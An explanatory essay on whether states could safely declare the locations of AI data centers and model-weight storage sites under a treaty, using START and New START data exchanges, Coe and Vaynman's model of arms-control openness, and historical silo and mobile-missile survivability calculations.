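# Declaring the locations of AI data centers under a treaty: what the START data exchanges show about theft and sabotage

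## What a declaration of location is, and why states have resisted it

In arms control, a declaration is a formal statement in which one party to a treaty tells another party, or an inspecting body, what it has and where it keeps it. The United States and Russia declared their long-range nuclear weapons this way under two treaties, START I and New START. A treaty on artificial intelligence might ask states to do the same for the large computing sites where companies and governments train and run AI models. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes one possible version, an agreement between the United States and China that would require each to declare any very large training run in advance.

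A declaration gives inspectors a list of sites to check and makes violations outside the list easier to identify. Suppose an American analyst learns that a Russian depot holds ten missiles. If Russia has declared nothing, the analyst knows only that Russia owns at least ten missiles. If Russia has declared its depots and left this one out, the analyst knows the ten missiles are a violation without having to count the rest of the arsenal. Inspectors can therefore spend their visits on the listed sites while satellites and spies search for undeclared ones.

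For AI, the obvious thing to list is the AI data center, a building or campus that houses large numbers of AI chips with their power and cooling. The other candidate is the weight-storage site, which is harder to pin down. Model weights are the numbers an AI model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A weight-storage site is any place where someone keeps a usable copy, which need not be where the developer trained the model.

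These sites face two dangers, theft and sabotage. Theft means the unauthorized copying of weights, which the owner may not notice because the original stays where it was. Sabotage means deliberate damage to a site or disruption of its work, anything from covert interference with equipment to a military attack. A list drawn up for inspectors could help a saboteur find the building to hit, and could help a thief work out which building, staff and networks are worth the effort. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, puts the military version of this problem at the center of its theory of arms control. It points out that a visit meant to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show the visitors how to attack the base.

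### The START treaties and their end

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991, and it expired on 5 December 2009. The United States and Russia signed New START on 8 April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, within a total of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Both treaties relied on a regular data exchange, in which each side submitted declarations to a shared database. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), the database listed the numbers, types and locations of the limited items, and inspections let each side check the other's reports. Each side also monitored the other with its national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own monitoring systems, chiefly reconnaissance satellites.

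Both countries completed their reductions by the February 2018 deadline, and in February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) that the pandemic had halted inspections in 2020 and that they never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that Russia could not allow American inspections of its nuclear sites during its confrontation with Washington and NATO. The United States still had the locations that Russia had already declared.

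New START expired on 5 February 2026, and by late November 2026 nothing had replaced it, so no treaty obliges Washington or Moscow to tell the other where its strategic weapons are. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. Donald Trump did not take up the offer and called instead for a "new, improved and modernized Treaty" (The Week, *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends*). He wanted China to join, but China refused, arguing that the two larger nuclear powers should cut their own arsenals first. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first leader-level talks on nuclear arms control since the treaty expired. They promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that they announced no concrete agreement.

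### The Soviet objection

Putin's reason for suspending New START is an old one. On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and allow each other's reconnaissance aircraft to fly over their territory. The plan became known as Open Skies, after the flights, but the blueprints would also have been a declaration of locations, far broader than either START treaty later required.

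Nikita Khrushchev answered at the buffet that evening. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the exchange would do nothing for disarmament and would only let each side's intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. He said the right course was to reduce armaments, which Eisenhower's plan left as they were. Eisenhower then remarked to Marshal Zhukov that during the war Zhukov would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime, and Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides against surprise attack.

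The same photographs could help a general plan an attack or help a government that feared one, and each speaker emphasized the use that suited him. Khrushchev's suspicion had some basis, since the plan was partly an attempt to reduce the secrecy around the Soviet military, according to *Open Skies*, a study of the 1955 proposal. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, raised objections in a letter in September 1955, and he declined aerial inspection again in February 1956, according to a chronology in the ICAAD archive.

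The same complaint ran through the talks on banning nuclear tests. Coe and Vaynman collect the evidence in the online appendix to their article. Soviet negotiators accepted that an ambiguous tremor might call for a visit, but they wanted visits to be voluntary, because mandatory ones would gather information irrelevant to the treaty, which was "in short, espionage". In a 1959 proposal to the United Nations, the Soviets argued that inspectors would need access to military sites before disarmament was complete, and that until then what they learned could harm the inspected state's security. They therefore proposed disarming in stages and expanding inspection with each stage. In 1963 a top secret paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that the Soviets worried mainly about the military risk that access to their territory "might yield additional target information" and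 so improve an American counterforce strike, meaning an attack on Soviet nuclear forces.

The 1963 paper listed a second Soviet concern, the dislike of any rival authority on Soviet soil. But the Soviet Union did accept some inspection, which suggests that its resistance was more than the reflex of a closed society. It agreed to on-site inspection in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, where this put no other Soviet military capability at risk, and during the talks of the mid-1960s on freezing missile numbers it proposed inspections of declared missiles and of the factories that made them. American officials also feared what inspection would reveal. A CIA estimate of 1951 observed that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviets less room for concealment and would expose more American secrets. Washington could sound keener on inspection because it expected Moscow to refuse, and it sometimes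 proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself. Internal Soviet records from these years are scarce, so this account of Soviet motives relies on public statements and on how American analysts interpreted them.

### Coe and Vaynman's model

Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states seldom agree to limit their arms, even though arming is expensive and both sides could gain by doing less of it. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side check. The remaining question is why states so often refuse to allow that.

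In their model, two states divide something they both want in each round. State B can invest in arms at a cost *k* per round, and each investment succeeds with probability *λ*. If it succeeds, B is stronger and state A must concede more. A can respond with a costly action, which may be an attack or an arms build-up. A detects an unsuccessful investment only with probability *τ*. While B stays closed, A depends on its own spies and satellites. If B opens up by admitting inspectors, permitting overflights or reporting information, *τ* rises. A declaration of locations is one way of opening up. The model's new element is that openness may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's.

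Under a deal, B stops arming and A gives B better terms in return. The deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that B must not find secret cheating worthwhile:

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *δλ* × *G* − *k*

*δ* is the weight, a little under 1, that both sides give to the next round compared with this one. *S* is the surplus the deal creates by letting both sides avoid arming and conflict. *G* is how much more B would get by becoming newly armed than it would get under punishment. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either because the new weapons work and become known or because the attempt fails and A detects it. The inequality sets a minimum level of detection, *τ*min. If satellites and spies already provide that much, the two sides can make what Coe and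 Vaynman call a closed deal, which needs no inspectors and does not require B to open up.

The security requirement applies when B does open up. A must not prefer to exploit what it has learned:

1 + *δW*(*τ*) − *k* + *δ*[*λN* + (1 − *λ*)*C*] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

*W*(*τ*) is A's payoff from conflict when B has opened itself to degree *τ*. *N* is B's payoff from conflict once it has armed, and *C* is its payoff without a deal if it shuts out the monitors and its first attempt to arm fails. The 1 stands for the current round, and the right-hand side is the total to be shared, now and later. If A's gain from exploiting its knowledge and B's gain from shutting out the monitors and arming add up to more than that total, no division of the stakes will keep both in the deal. Since *W* rises as B opens up, there is a maximum safe level of openness, *τ*max. An open deal is possible only if *τ*min is no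 higher than *τ*max.

Surprisingly, on this account, distrust prevents arms control only when the openness needed to reassure A would also help A in a conflict. If openness gave A no such help, a deal would always be available, however strong B's temptation to cheat. B could open up until A was satisfied, and neither side would be militarily worse off than without a deal.

How bad the side effect is depends on what has to be inspected and what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the fissile material for bombs with a ban on turning it into bombs. Production is slow, hard to disguise and confined to a few large plants. Bomb-making is quick and small-scale, and a state could do it at many military bases, so inspectors would have to search all of them. They add that inspection gives away little where civilian firms with no security role own the relevant sites and the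 press reports freely, but may give away a great deal where the military runs the sites.

AI data centers fall between these cases. Daley, who applies the theory to AI, notes that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is promising to monitor because it is a physical industrial installation with visible power demands. Yet one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs. He adds that a state must consider what an opponent could infer from the same data years later with better tools. This matters less for locations than for records of chip use, since an address is plain from the start, but an opponent's understanding of what the building is for might change.

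Their study of the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles, shows how the limits changed. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but these missiles were on mobile launchers that could move at night, so unilateral monitoring was not enough. In the talks of 1980–83, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might have learned about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. In the second round, from 1985, the Americans asked for intrusive inspection at just one production facility, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviets could still hide some violations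 under this arrangement, but the United States judged that it provided enough transparency.

The Soviet leadership had meanwhile come to see inspection as less dangerous. Memoirs and Politburo accounts show that it concluded the military had resisted inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspectors would embarrass the generals without much affecting the balance of power. This supports the theory, since a deal followed once both sides judged the risk mild. It also shows that a government can overestimate the security risk of openness for decades. However, most of the secrets at stake in the INF talks were designs and quantities, so the case is weaker evidence about the danger of revealing locations.

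The main criticism of the model concerns *τ*min, which the equations treat as a fact about weapons and sensors. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, argues that politicians largely decide how much monitoring is enough. In early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismology constrained the choice, because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but it did not determine either number. Opponents of a ban could also emphasize cavity decoupling, a way of muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber. The technique was real, but how well a cheat could use it depended on geology and engineering, and critics were free to assume the worst. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

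Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic quarrels are so bitter because the trade-off is usually severe, and each government refuses the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the other's hawks. This fits the test ban fairly well, since the tests it left out were the ones that needed inspectors. It does not explain why seven inspections would have satisfied the hawks, or show that they would not have demanded more.

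Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, asks why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how they could verify an agreement. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, describes Cold War arms control as one tool in a strategy for preventing war and containing challenges to the dominance of the two superpowers. If he is right, a mild trade-off makes a deal possible without making it likely. These criticisms weaken the model as a forecast of when states will sign. They weaken the security requirement much less, and that requirement is what matters for declaring a site, because the declaring state must still consider what the other side could do with the list, whatever led them to negotiate.

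### The argument from START

The START treaties suggest an answer to that question, which runs in four steps:

1. The parties to START I and New START declared where they based their strategic weapons.
2. Those declarations did not make the weapons fatally vulnerable.
3. AI data centers and weight-storage sites resemble those weapons in the relevant respects.
4. States can therefore declare AI sites at acceptable risk.

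The treaty texts are enough to settle the first step. The second is a claim about survivability, the ability of a force or facility to keep working after an attack. Supporting it requires an explanation as well as the historical record. The fact that neither side attacked is weak evidence by itself, because fear of retaliation may have protected weapons that the declarations had left exposed.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Daley gives one reason to doubt. He thinks nuclear arms control is a useful guide to method for AI but a poor guide to strategy. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that it was vulnerable to the other. A state that expects a lead in AI to bring it a lasting monopoly has no such reason for restraint, and its rival may have a stronger motive to steal or destroy what it has built. Another reason for doubt is that a thief who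 copies a set of weights has the model itself, whereas a missile is valuable because it can be launched.

In the fourth step, "acceptable" has to refer to the risk that the declaration adds. An opponent may already know where a data center is, and the site would then be in danger with or without a treaty. The added risk depends on what an opponent learns from the declaration beyond what it already knows or could easily find out. Khrushchev objected on these grounds in 1955, when he complained that the blueprints would confirm fragments. There may be little left to confirm about a campus that satellites have photographed since the foundations went in. But the declaration might be the only way an opponent would ever learn of an unmarked building that holds a spare copy of the weights.

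## What START and New START made each side declare

Under both treaties, each side told the other where its missiles, submarines and bombers were based, how many of each type it kept at each base, and where every missile silo stood. The lists had deliberate gaps, and each government had to keep most of the information it received out of public view.

### Bases, numbers and types

START I kept its data in a Memorandum of Understanding attached to the treaty. New START had a database, which the US government explained to the Senate in the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. The database opens with national totals for deployed missiles and bombers, for the warheads counted on them, and for launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. Separate sections cover land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, with figures for each base. For a missile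 base, Russia reported the number of missiles in launchers, missiles outside launchers, launchers, and warheads on the deployed missiles. The national totals were the sums of these entries, so inspectors who checked one base were also checking part of the total.

The warhead figures cover only part of the arsenal. New START counted the warheads on each deployed missile, but it assigned one warhead to each deployed bomber because neither country normally kept its bombers loaded. The bombs and cruise missiles stayed in storage on or near the air bases. The treaty did not limit stored warheads, and the US government thought later negotiations should deal with them.

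Each side had to declare many places besides bases. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (New START) allowed a party to keep spare missiles only at certain kinds of site, such as submarine bases, factories, repair or storage facilities, and test ranges. It limited a missile's transit between sites to 30 days. Keeping a spare missile in an undeclared depot therefore broke the treaty, regardless of how many missiles the party had in total.

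A closed site stayed in the database as a "formerly declared facility", and inspectors could go back to check that nobody was using it for banned purposes. The two sides could leave a few places unlisted. Each side chose which of its training facilities to declare, and Russia did not have to declare the test range it leased at Leninsk in Kazakhstan, although it had to report any missile it moved there or back.

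### Coordinates, maps, photographs and serial numbers

START I required a latitude and longitude for almost everything on the list, under rules in the US State Department's *Annex J Other Requirements*. This included the silos and the launch control centers, from which crews fire the missiles. A training ground or test range smaller than ten square kilometers needed one reference point, and a larger one needed a series of points around its edge. Each country used its usual coordinate system.

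The maps, which the treaties call site diagrams, revealed more than the coordinates did. A START I diagram was a scale drawing of a facility, with its boundary, its road and rail entrances, and a reference point of known position. It had to show every structure that could hold a declared weapon or its support equipment, including the outlines of underground ones. It could omit buildings with entrances too small for a missile or its equipment, such as offices and guardrooms.

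The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* lists what New START required for each kind of base. For a silo base, each side supplied a map of the whole base with the location and designation of every silo, and a more detailed plan of the maintenance facility. For a base with mobile missiles, the diagrams showed the fixed structures and the roads connecting them. For a submarine base, they showed the piers, the storage area for spare missiles, and the waters within five kilometers of the shore. For an air base, they showed the runways, shelters, hangars, and every other place where a bomber might park.

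The photographs showed inspectors what each type of weapon looked like, not where the weapons were. Annex J called for sharp black-and-white pictures with a measuring rod beside the object. A road-mobile launcher had to be photographed without its tarpaulin, once with a missile and once without. New START required new photographs only for types not already photographed under START I.

A unique identifier is a permanent serial number on a single weapon. Under START I, only missiles for mobile launchers had to carry one. New START extended the requirement to every land-based missile, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber. Each side applied the numbers in its own way, and the United States planned to use its bombers' existing tail numbers. Where a canister or silo hid the missile, the owner repeated the number on the canister or near the launcher so that inspectors could read it without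 removing the missile.

These numbers allowed each side to track individual weapons as well as totals. At least 48 hours before a solid-fueled missile left its factory, the owner reported the missile's type and number and the factory's coordinates, which gave the other side time to point a satellite at the gate. Later notices used the same number when the missile moved. An inspector could find a discrepancy without counting missiles, by reading a number that the database listed at another location.

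### The timetable

The two treaties set similar schedules for exchanging data. The US State Department's *Protocol on Notifications Relating to the Treaty* lists the START I deadlines.

| What each side sent | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Site diagrams | Within 30 days of signature | Within 45 days of signature |
| First full set of data | Within 30 days of entry into force | Within 45 days of entry into force |
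| Full update | Within 30 days of the end of each six-month period | The same |
| Individual changes | Within five days, in most cases | Within five days, except for warhead numbers |

New START was signed on 8 April 2010, which made the diagrams due by 23 May, and Defence IQ reports that the two sides exchanged them that May. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Senate approved the treaty about seven months later, on 22 December, by 71 votes to 26. Exchanging the diagrams before that vote was probably a small risk, since many of the same bases had appeared in the START I diagrams. It would be riskier for sites that no earlier treaty had covered, because a government cannot take a diagram back if ratification fails.

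The first full set of data was due by 22 March 2011 and had to be accurate as of 5 February, the day the treaty took effect. The first six-month period started on 1 March, so the first update was due by 30 September. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* states that including a number in the first exchange did not mean the other party agreed with it, and inspections were meant to test it.

Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, starting 60 days after the treaty entered into force. Ten could go to missile, submarine and bomber bases, where inspectors checked the number and types of weapons and the warheads on selected missiles. The other eight could go to places such as storage sites, repair facilities and formerly declared facilities. The visiting team named the site it would inspect at the point of entry, within four hours of landing, so the host had little time to remove a discrepancy.

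Between updates, the five-day notices kept the database current. If an American crew took a missile out of its silo for maintenance, the missile and the silo both became "non-deployed", and the United States had five days to report the date, the location and the missile's identifier. Russia therefore learned within days that a particular silo was empty. Under START I, a party that began digging a new silo also had five days to report its coordinates and the date excavation began. Under New START, each side reported warhead numbers only in the six-month update.

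### "Based" and "located"

Because weapons can be moved, New START distinguished between where an item is "based" (the facility to which its owner has assigned it) and where it is "located" (wherever it is at the moment).

Suppose Russia assigns a bomber to air base A, and the bomber flies to air base B and stays for a week. The database still lists it as based at A, and if an update falls in that week, it also lists the bomber as located at B. Only the entry at A counts toward the treaty limits, so the bomber is not counted twice. Russia must report the visit because it lasts more than 24 hours, and must report again when the visit ends. If the bomber goes abroad, Russia has to name only the region it is visiting.

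START I had a narrower rule. It required a notice only when the bomber visited a declared or formerly declared site for more than 24 hours, and the owner then had eight hours to send it. The other side might therefore not learn of the bomber's arrival until 32 hours after it landed. Neither treaty required a visit notice for a bomber that left within a day.

When the United States sent bombers to Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona for conversion or elimination, New START treated them as located there but based at an operating air base until that work was complete, even if they would never return to it. For a submarine, the database listed a home base but not its position at sea.

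A silo does not move, so the location that the START parties declared for it was also its actual location. For weapons that moved, the declarations reliably gave the assigned location but only sometimes the actual one. AI data centers do not move, so in that respect they are more like silos than bombers. But a copy of a model's weights can move from one building to another over a network, so declaring the site where a developer normally keeps the weights might not show where every copy is.

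### What the declarations left out

Some of the gaps concerned mobile missiles. Under START I, a base for road-mobile missiles had small restricted areas, with fixed shelters for the launchers, and a much larger deployment area around them. The owner supplied a diagram of each restricted area. For the deployment area, Annex J required only coordinates joined by straight lines, so the other side had its outline but no map of the roads or structures inside. New START did not limit where deployed mobile launchers could go. START I let a party suspend its notifications while it dispersed its forces in an operational emergency.

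The gap for submarines in overhaul had a different purpose, which was to keep inspectors out of the shipyard. A submarine might spend a long period there, but New START listed it at its home base, much as START I had. If the database had listed the shipyard, inspectors could have asked to visit it, and the *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that neither side could adequately protect the sensitive equipment there during an inspection. Satellites could usually see the submarine anyway. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the two sides reduced openness where more of it would have harmed the inspected state and added little to detection.

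START I made a similar exception for rail garrisons, the depots for missiles on trains. The diagrams showed the rail lines and most structures big enough to hold a missile, but not the structures for storing reentry vehicles, the parts of a missile that carry warheads through the atmosphere.

### Why rounding the coordinates hid little

Both treaties gave the position of a silo only to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, a minute being one-sixtieth of a degree. The resulting uncertainty depends on where the silo is. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 km everywhere. Lines of longitude converge toward the poles, so a minute of longitude shrinks with the cosine of the latitude. At 48 degrees north it is

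1.85 km × cos 48° ≈ 1.24 km

Rounding moves a position by at most half a minute in each direction, or about 0.93 km north or south and 0.62 km east or west. In the worst case both errors reach their maximum, and the distance between the silo and its recorded position is

√(0.93² + 0.62²) ≈ 1.1 km

The rounded position narrows the search for a silo to a rectangle of about 2.3 square kilometers. If the silo is equally likely to be anywhere in that rectangle, the average error is about 0.6 km. An error that large matters to someone aiming at a silo built to survive all but a very close hit, so the rounding might look like a serious safeguard.

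It was not much of one, because the same government also received a map of the base with every silo marked. The map by itself was not necessarily more precise. Annex J allowed a page as small as 21 by 27.9 cm, with the base filling about 80 percent of one dimension. A base 100 km across would then fill about 22 cm, and one millimeter would represent roughly 450 meters. But the map also showed the major roads and the silos' positions relative to one another. An analyst could match that pattern to a satellite photograph, identify each silo, and measure its position from the photograph. American satellites could already count missiles in fixed silos before START I, so for many silos the declaration would have confirmed a position the other side had already measured.

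The rules on rounding also suggest that the negotiators cared more about telling sites apart than about hiding them, although the rules do not state a reason. For most other kinds of site, START I required coordinates in seconds when two places of the same type or appearance lay within a minute of each other. If a party still could not tell two such places apart, it could ask for clarification, and the owner had to explain the difference or supply more precise coordinates within 15 days. For silos, coordinates to the minute were often precise enough to show which one a notice referred to.

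Rounding would have protected the silos better against someone who obtained the coordinates but had neither the maps nor the satellites. The treaties guarded against such people mainly by keeping the coordinates secret.

### Who could see the data

The governments exchanged the coordinates without making them public. Paragraph 18 of Annex J to START I prohibited a party from publishing the coordinates, site diagrams or coastal diagrams it had received, unless the parties agreed otherwise. A party could still publish its own, and could share those it received with officials who needed them to carry out the treaty.

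Other rules covered the public release of the notices that the parties sent each other at and between updates. The US State Department's *Annex 1 Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002) sorts these notices by sensitivity. Most could be released three months after the activity they described, including those on the six-month data, bomber visits and the start of work on a new silo. For a second group, which included notices of exercises that dispersed mobile missiles, the party that had supplied the information could extend the delay indefinitely. A third group stayed confidential, including the identifiers of mobile missiles and reports of weapons lost in accidents. The receiving government could not publish the coordinates of any location or the name of any person in any notice. The public might therefore learn after three months that Russia had started a new silo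 at a named base, but not the silo's exact location.

New START entitled the public to less information than START I had, even though the two governments told each other more about individual weapons. Article VII let either side publish the three aggregate totals for both countries. Under paragraph 5, a government needed the agreement of the treaty's joint commission to release anything else it had learned about the other side's forces, such as the number of missiles at a particular base. Paragraph 6 made coordinates, unique identifiers and diagrams confidential unless the commission agreed to release them.

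Each side kept the right to publish data about its own forces, though paragraph 6 leaves a small doubt about coordinates because it does not repeat START I's explicit exception for the party that supplied them. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* describes the right to release one's own data as a matter of course, and it seems unlikely that either government meant to need the other's consent to publish its own coordinates.

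These rules did not stop the recipient from using the lists to plan an attack. Annex J restricted one item, the diagrams of coastlines and waters at submarine bases, to specified inspection procedures. It placed no similar restriction on silo coordinates. Such a restriction would have been almost impossible to check, since a military planner can consult a list without leaving any trace the other side could see.

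Neither set of rules included a date when secrecy would end or a provision that it would continue after the treaty expired. It is therefore unclear whether New START's ban on publication still binds Washington and Moscow now that the treaty has expired.

The START record is therefore evidence about the risks of telling a rival, but offers little evidence about the risks of telling everyone. Each side disclosed its sites to a government that already had reconnaissance satellites, a large intelligence service and its own list that could be exposed if the secrecy rules broke down. Publication would add recipients with none of these, such as a criminal group that could never have found the sites alone. A treaty with many members could have a similar effect if each one received the full list, because the list could leak from any of them. Even START I came to have five parties, since Belarus, Kazakhstan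 and Ukraine joined Russia and the United States in carrying it out.

Keeping a silo's location secret from the public does little to protect it, because the rival that receives the list is also the most likely attacker. Secrecy could do more to protect an AI data center or a site that stores model weights, since these might also attract thieves and saboteurs from outside the treaty.

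## Why declared missiles could still survive an attack

The second step of the argument from START is that declaring the weapons' locations did not make them fatally vulnerable. Survivability is a property of the whole nuclear force, because a government can deter an attack if it could lose most of its missiles and still devastate the attacker.

Concrete and steel protected American and Russian missiles in silos, movement protected missiles on trucks and trains, and the sea hid submarines. Having many weapons helped protect all of them, because an attacker has a limited number of warheads. Declaring locations weakened some of these protections more than others, so the effect depended on the type of weapon.

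### Silos

A silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground, closed by a heavy door, that holds one missile ready to fire. The US State Department's *START Treaty* shows that START I confined deployed silos to missile bases, so the owner could not keep a few extra ones hidden elsewhere. After the data exchange, the other side had a map of every silo and knew which types of missile each base held, but it still had no cheap way to destroy the silos.

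A warhead destroys a silo if it explodes close enough, and the greatest distance at which it does so is the lethal radius. This distance is longer for a more powerful explosion and shorter for a stronger silo. Warheads aimed at one point also scatter around it. Analysts measure the scatter by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half the warheads land. If the errors follow a bell curve of equal width in every direction, the chance of landing within a distance *r* of the aim point is 1 − e^(−*r*²/2*σ*²), where *σ* is the width of the curve. By definition this chance is one half when *r* equals the CEP. Solving for *σ* and setting *r* to the lethal radius gives the probability of destroying the silo:

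*P* = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

If a warhead has a lethal radius of 250 meters and a CEP of 100 meters, values chosen only for illustration, the ratio is 2.5 and its square is 6.25. The silo's chance of surviving is then 0.5^6.25, or about 1.3 percent. With a CEP of 250 meters, it would be 50 percent, and with 500 meters, about 84 percent. Halving the CEP helps the attacker as much as doubling the lethal radius, which would take roughly eight times the explosive power. Silos therefore became much easier to destroy as missiles became more accurate.

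The formula assumes that the attacker knows where the silo is. In this example, an attacker who had only the rounded coordinates would have about a 9 percent chance of destroying the silo, down from 99 percent. Keeping the locations secret would therefore have protected silos very well, but satellites had already found them.

Even when an attacker knows where every silo is, it can use up more warheads than it destroys. Suppose a country has 400 silos, each holding a missile with one warhead, and 15 percent of the attacker's warheads fail to arrive or explode. If the attacker sends one warhead to each silo, about 60 missiles survive. If it sends two, and their failures are independent, about 9 survive. The larger attack uses 800 warheads, more than half of New START's limit of 1,550, to destroy about 391. This leaves the attacker weaker relative to its victim, and it still faces the victim's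 submarines.

Having many warheads protects a country much less when they sit on a few missiles. START I allowed each side 154 deployed heavy missiles carrying 1,540 warheads, or ten each. An attacker sending two warheads to each missile would use 308 to destroy 1,540. If the owner had put the same 1,540 warheads on single-warhead missiles in separate silos, the attacker would have needed 3,080. A developer that puts most of its AI chips in a few very large campuses is closer to the ten-warhead case.

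Americans argued about such calculations in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Some feared that accurate Soviet missiles with several warheads each could destroy nearly all the American silos in a single attack, and this fear motivated the plan to move MX missiles among thousands of shelters. Others doubted that a real attack would go as well as calculated. The formula centers the scatter of warheads on the silo, but missiles tested on one route might be consistently off target on another. If the center of the scatter were 200 meters from the silo, the 99 percent in the example would fall to about 65. The first explosion might also destroy or deflect the second warhead, so sending two would gain less than calculated.

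The owner could also fire its missiles before the attack arrived, leaving the attacker to hit empty silos. This is dangerous because leaders would have only minutes to decide and their warning systems could be wrong. *The Future of Russian-US Strategic Arms Reductions*, the summary of a conference that discussed a possible START III treaty, gives an example from the American weapons expert Theodore Postol. Russia might at first mistake a missile from a French submarine for an American or British one, and its leaders would need time to find out who was attacking. Postol wanted forces that would let them wait and see, but missiles that survive only if launched early do not give them that time.

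This argument took place about a decade before START I required either side to declare where its silos were. Both camps assumed that the Soviet Union already knew the locations of the American silos, and they disagreed about what its missiles could do to them. If a silo in a known position survives, it is because destroying it would take a lot of the attacker's resources and there are many others, so declaring its position changes little.

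### Missiles on roads and rails

A road-mobile launcher is a heavy truck that carries, raises and fires a missile. START I required each side to base these launchers in restricted areas of no more than 5 square kilometers, with at most ten launchers in each. Every restricted area had to lie inside a deployment area, which could cover up to 125,000 square kilometers, a little less than Greece. The other side had a diagram of each restricted area and knew how many launchers belonged to it. Under the treaty, the owner could not build shelters there for more launchers than it had declared.

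At home, then, the launchers were very exposed. A truck is much easier to wreck than a silo, and so is the shelter it parks in. Suppose that one warhead disables any launcher within 5 kilometers. It covers

π × 5² ≈ 78.5 square kilometers

which is more than 15 times the largest permitted restricted area. One warhead could therefore destroy all ten launchers, a far better bargain for the attacker than a silo offers. The declaration told it exactly where to aim.

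Road-mobile launchers were safer once they drove out of the gate. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* uses the term "routine movement" for a trip out and back for training, maintenance or testing. A launcher could make such trips anywhere in its deployment area without the owner notifying the other side, and START I did not limit how many could be out at once. Location uncertainty meant that the other side did not know where any launcher was at a given moment, even though it knew the outline of the area and how many launchers might be in it.

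An attacker that cannot find the launchers could try to destroy everything in the area, which strategists call a barrage. Under the same assumption about the warhead, the largest permitted deployment area would take

125,000 / 78.5 ≈ 1,600 warheads

This is more than the 1,550 warheads New START allowed each country to deploy in total. Circles also leave gaps unless they overlap, so covering every point would take about 1,900. START I allowed 4,900 warheads on land-based and submarine-launched missiles. At 1,600 per area, that was enough to barrage about three of them, with almost nothing left for silos, submarine bases or airfields.

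A real attack might require fewer warheads than this calculation suggests. If each warhead disabled launchers within 8 kilometers, the attacker would need only about 620. The launchers are also heavy trucks that cannot drive everywhere. If they had to stay on or near 2,000 kilometers of usable road, and each warhead covered a 10-kilometer stretch, about 200 warheads would be enough. START I did not require the owner to declare those roads, but the other side could map them from space.

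The conference summary reports a skeptical view of Russia's mobile missiles, apparently also Postol's. On this view, the missiles could be made survivable if the attacker's forces were too small to barrage their operating areas and Russia dispersed them properly, but neither condition held at the time. New START's lower limits later went some way toward meeting the first condition, but they could not ensure that a government would pay for the fuel, crews and repairs needed to keep its launchers moving.

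So the warhead limit, which has now expired, gave the launchers some protection from the country that had received their locations. An AI treaty that listed data centers would not limit the drones, saboteurs or hackers available to attack them unless the parties negotiated those limits separately.

START I confined mobile launchers to deployment areas to make them easier to count, not to protect them, because launchers that can drive away are difficult to count. New START dropped those areas and set no limit on where a deployed launcher could be. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, both sides considered mobile missiles survivable in the field "and therefore stabilizing", so the treaty let them operate there unhampered. The reasoning is that a government confident that some of its missiles would survive an attack has less reason to fire them early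 in a crisis. By the time of New START, every missile had to carry a serial number, which probably made it easier to give up the deployment areas.

START I set no geographical limit on the routine movements of trains carrying missiles, but no more than half of the deployed rail launchers could be away on such trips at one time. Neither side could have more than seven rail garrisons, or more than five parking sites in each. These rules helped each side keep count of the other's launchers, but they also gave it a short list of places where it could expect to find many of the trains on an ordinary day.

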